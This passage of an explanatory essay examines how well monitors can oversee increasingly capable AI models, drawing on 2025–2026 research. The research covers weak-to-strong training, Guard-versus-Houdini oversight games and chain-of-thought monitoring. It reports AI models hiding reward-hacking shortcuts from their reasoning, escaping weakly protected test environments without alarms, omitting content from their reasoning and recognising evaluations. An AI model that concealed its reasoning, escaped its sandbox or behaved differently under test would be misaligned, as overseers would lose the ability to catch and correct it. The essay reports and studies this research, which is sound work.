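A redesigned test showed a clear dependence on the digits in Fable and almost none in two other Claude models, which had no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some digits more than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov set in advance. An unmarked model from another developer also showed an effect as large as Fable's. Later, after Anthropic added watermarks to the two other Claude models, one of them showed the same effect without refusals.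 That makes a watermark the likelier explanation, but an auditor without the key or access to the detector still has to rely largely on what the company says.

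## What does the record predict for monitors that oversee stronger models?

Monitors will probably keep catching misbehaviour that an AI model plans in writing, but will likely miss more as models learn to do harder work without writing down their reasoning. The face anti-spoofing record supports only part of this forecast, because an AI developer trains the model it monitors, while a bank doesn't control how a fraudster makes a mask.

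### A cheaper judge of a more capable model

AI models increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running code, browsing the web and using other software. A monitor reviews an agent's work and scores how suspicious it looks. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the action or refers it to a person. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

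The monitor is usually another language model, often a weaker one. Reviewing everything with the strongest model is expensive, and a developer that doubts its newest model has little reason to trust a second copy of it as the judge. The monitor may see the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem before it acts or answers), or both.

The table applies the four conditions for a lasting detector.

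| | Passive selfie check | Monitor of a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Mostly traces of copying or generation | Actions, and reasoning that the model writes because it helps with hard tasks |
| Practice | Possible if an attacker can keep signing up | Mainly in training, if the monitor's verdicts affect the reward |
| Labelled examples | Often only after a fraud comes to light | Few real ones, so researchers stage misbehaviour |
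| Tolerable false alarms | A few percent | Depends on the cost of a second look |

A monitor can read a model's reasoning because the model has to work through hard problems in written steps, much as a spoofing detector could look for dots in a photo because the attacker had to print it. Injection attacks made printing unnecessary, so the dots disappeared. If a model could solve a hard problem without writing anything, the monitor would likewise have no reasoning to read.

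The comparison with faces works less well for what the detector has to judge, because the right answer can be unclear, as it can be for an essay that a person and a model wrote together. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) found that monitors often flagged agents that had tried and failed to carry out a malicious task. The answer key counted those flags as false alarms.

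A monitor may also have to judge code it couldn't have written, whereas a face detector doesn't need to know how to make a mask. The monitor can then miss evidence in plain view. The theoretical limit on detectors describes the best possible detector, so a weak monitor may fall far short of it. On the other hand, a model may do harm by mistake and not try to hide it, whereas anyone who holds up a mask intends to deceive.

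### Training a strong model with weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the capability gap in training rather than in monitoring. They asked how well a strong model can learn a task from a weaker model's flawed labels. The answer matters for monitors because people may eventually have to train a strong monitor on examples that they can't label reliably themselves. The experiment had three steps:

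1. Train a small model on correct labels and measure its accuracy.
2. Have the small model label new examples, and train a large model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the share of the gap between the two models that the weak labels recover:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

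If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

On 22 language benchmarks, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap when trained on the smallest supervisor's labels. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers added a training term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap when the supervisor was one of the smallest, but sometimes more than 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size.

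The third task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, is probably the closest to monitoring because it involves judging another model's output. On this task, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

Larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which is encouraging, but they were not trying to deceive their supervisors. Their original training data also included plenty of human-level work, so their abilities may have been easier to draw out than superhuman abilities would be.

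### Contests against a stronger opponent

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap with games in which a "Guard" model tries to stop a "Houdini" model. For each game, every model gets one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The scores use the Elo system from chess:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score) / 400))

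A Guard that is 400 points behind therefore wins 1 game in 11, or 9%.

The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. They fitted straight lines to the results to predict how often a Guard would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher.

| Game | Guard's task | Predicted success | Side that gains more from general ability |
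|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret opponent in a group | 13.5% | Guard |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | Houdini |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% | Guard |

A judge who guesses would be right in half the debates, so even the best figure is poor. All four figures already assume the best possible use of intermediate models, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, that model checks the next, and every check has to succeed.

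Such a chain helps only if the Guard has an advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. Suppose that advantage is 400 points, and both sides gain one point in the game for each point of general ability. Against an opponent 400 points more able, a single check succeeds half the time. Two checks across gaps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four checks across gaps of 100 points, all four succeed 52% of the time. Without the 400-point advantage, a single check is best, but it succeeds only 9% of the time.

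The fitted lines also show why the last column of the table matters. The Guard's lead in the game is

lead = c + (m_G − m_H) × a − m_H × gap,

where c is a constant for the game, a is the Guard's general ability, gap is the opponent's advantage in general ability, and m_G and m_H are the points that each side gains in the game per point of general ability. If both models improve equally, the gap stays the same and the Guard gains ground whenever m_G is larger, as it is in three of the four games. If a developer keeps an old monitor while its agents improve, only the gap grows, and the lead shrinks unless m_H is zero.

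The line for Backdoor Code is less alarming than it looks. More capable models did better only because they produced a working flaw more often. They were no better at hiding one from the Guard.

These predictions are rough because the models were told to play roles, the Wargames result depends on the verdict of a third model that narrates the story, and Chatbot Arena votes are an imperfect measure of ability. The success rates also can't be compared with missed-attack rates, because nobody held the Guards' false-alarm rate fixed.

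### What monitors gain from reading the reasoning

Guan and colleagues tested monitors more directly. Their score combines both kinds of error:

monitorability = (1 − missed-attack rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 5% of harmless work scores 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, and a coin toss scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates.

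Across 13 evaluations, monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the agent's actions and answers. Longer reasoning generally made an agent easier to monitor. Weak monitors improved when they used more computation on each case, and they improved faster if they could read the reasoning.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that developers can make monitoring easier by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model is slightly less capable and uses more computation, drawbacks that the company calls a "monitorability tax". Asking the agent questions afterwards also helped, though its replies alone added less than the reasoning it wrote before them.

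Monitors had the most trouble catching misbehaviour that an agent could carry out without reasoning about it. In one set of tests, the agent's tools failed or essential information was missing, and the agent only had to pretend it had finished the task. Guan and colleagues found that monitors did miss misbehaviour there, while the misses they checked in their other tests of misbehaviour seemed to come from wrong labels. But several of the 13 evaluations test something other than misbehaviour, such as whether a monitor can tell which theorem an agent used. The monitors were all OpenAI models, which may have favoured the company's own agents.

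Ordinary software can also help a weak monitor. *Back to Basics* (2026) gave six weak monitors the output of three program-analysis tools along with the record of an agent's work. The monitors caught more misbehaviour at a 5% false-alarm rate, with little extra computation. This is like adding a depth camera to a face check, because the tools supply evidence that the monitor would have trouble extracting alone. A 5% false-alarm rate is still high for routine use, when most tasks are harmless.

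### When training penalises what a model writes

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes an accident during training at Google. A penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a good grade without doing the task properly, was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

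Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought the problem had shrunk by 61%. If the two percentages are shares of all shortcuts on comparable tasks, then for every 100 shortcuts before the penalty, the model discussed 89 and hid 11. Afterwards it discussed about 35 and hid about 20. The total would have fallen by about 45%, while the number hidden from a monitor would have nearly doubled.

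The same thing happens when someone trains a generator against a detector, as Ye and colleagues did with images. Nobody at Google was trying to fool a monitor, but penalising visible shortcuts rewards a model for hiding them as well as for avoiding them. The important difference is that a developer can leave written reasoning out of the reward, as Google does to avoid this problem, while a fraudster has no reason to stop practising against the detector.

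OpenAI has also produced the effect on purpose, to test whether its evaluations could detect it. Guan and colleagues rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply, mostly because it wrote much less, and it eventually produced single filler words such as "Weasel". They penalised a second model for mentioning three topics, including cheating on its reward. Monitorability dropped in only one of the 13 evaluations, and only slightly, probably because those topics seldom came up in training. Narrow training pressure may therefore do little damage, but a developer with only a few evaluations could easily miss it.

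Leaving reasoning out of the reward may not be enough. Length limits encourage a model to compress its reasoning, and training pressure on final answers can also affect the text before them.

### Measured changes during 2026

At the end of 2025, the evidence was fairly reassuring. Guan and colleagues followed two large training runs and found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, hadn't materially reduced monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning.

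By November, the company's researchers were less optimistic. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they do write. Better text prediction and some architectural changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could improve the second. The researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

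The UK institute's measurements point the same way. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than they expected. The table shows two of the institute's results, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier models | Recent models |
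|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave a weakly protected test environment that succeeded and raised no alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a newer, unidentified model) |

The second row has several caveats. The monitor saw only actions, the institute tested Mythos 5.2 before release with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. Attempts counted only if they succeeded, so part of the rise may come from greater skill rather than better concealment, as in Backdoor Code. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions.

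Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this without being asked. Most of these results therefore show that models are getting better at working without leaving evidence, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

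### Reasons for pessimism and optimism

The pessimistic case is that monitors would miss unfamiliar behaviour. The winner of the 2024 face anti-spoofing competition missed 35% of one new kind of attack, and a monitor trained on staged misbehaviour may do no better on a kind that nobody thought to stage. The deepfake record suggests that a monitor's performance would drop most when a new kind of model appears, such as one that reasons without text, rather than decline steadily each year. There would also be few real examples of misbehaviour for retraining.

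Models can also recognise tests, a problem with no counterpart in the face anti-spoofing record, because a silicone mask looks the same in a laboratory as at a bank. In one test in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weak evidence that the model behaves well elsewhere.

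An optimist would reply that AI developers have advantages that developers of face detectors never had. They choose the model's training, so they can avoid rewarding concealment, and they can look inside the model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals. Further layers include a reviewing model, an investigating agent and people. If a first layer wrongly flags 5% of a million harmless tasks and a second wrongly confirms 2% of those, people have to check only 1,000. But requiring both layers to agree also means more misses, because two layers that each independently catch 90% of misbehaviour will together confirm only 81%.

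Monitors can improve along with the models they oversee, just as general language models got better at recognising AI-written text. Models have also left plenty of evidence in recent incidents. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published by the evaluation organisation METR, Rein (2026) writes that current models still seem relatively bad at concealing what they do. In one incident he links to, an OpenAI monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run.

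Optimism about monitors is better supported for today's models, because the evidence for it comes from real incidents. But measured trends show a decline in the signs that made those incidents easy to notice, so pessimism is more justified for later models. Access to a model's internals could make up for that loss, but probes that work on one model would need retesting on the next, just as face detectors need retesting on each new kind of mask.

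Safer models could also compensate for weaker monitoring. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) raises the possibility that models are becoming safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Suppose misbehaviour falls from 1,000 to 200 cases per million tasks, while the share that monitors miss rises from 10% to 40%. Undetected cases then fall from 100 to 80 per million. But developers estimate the rate of misbehaviour largely from monitors and tests, so if monitors miss more, the measured rate can fall even when models haven't become safer.
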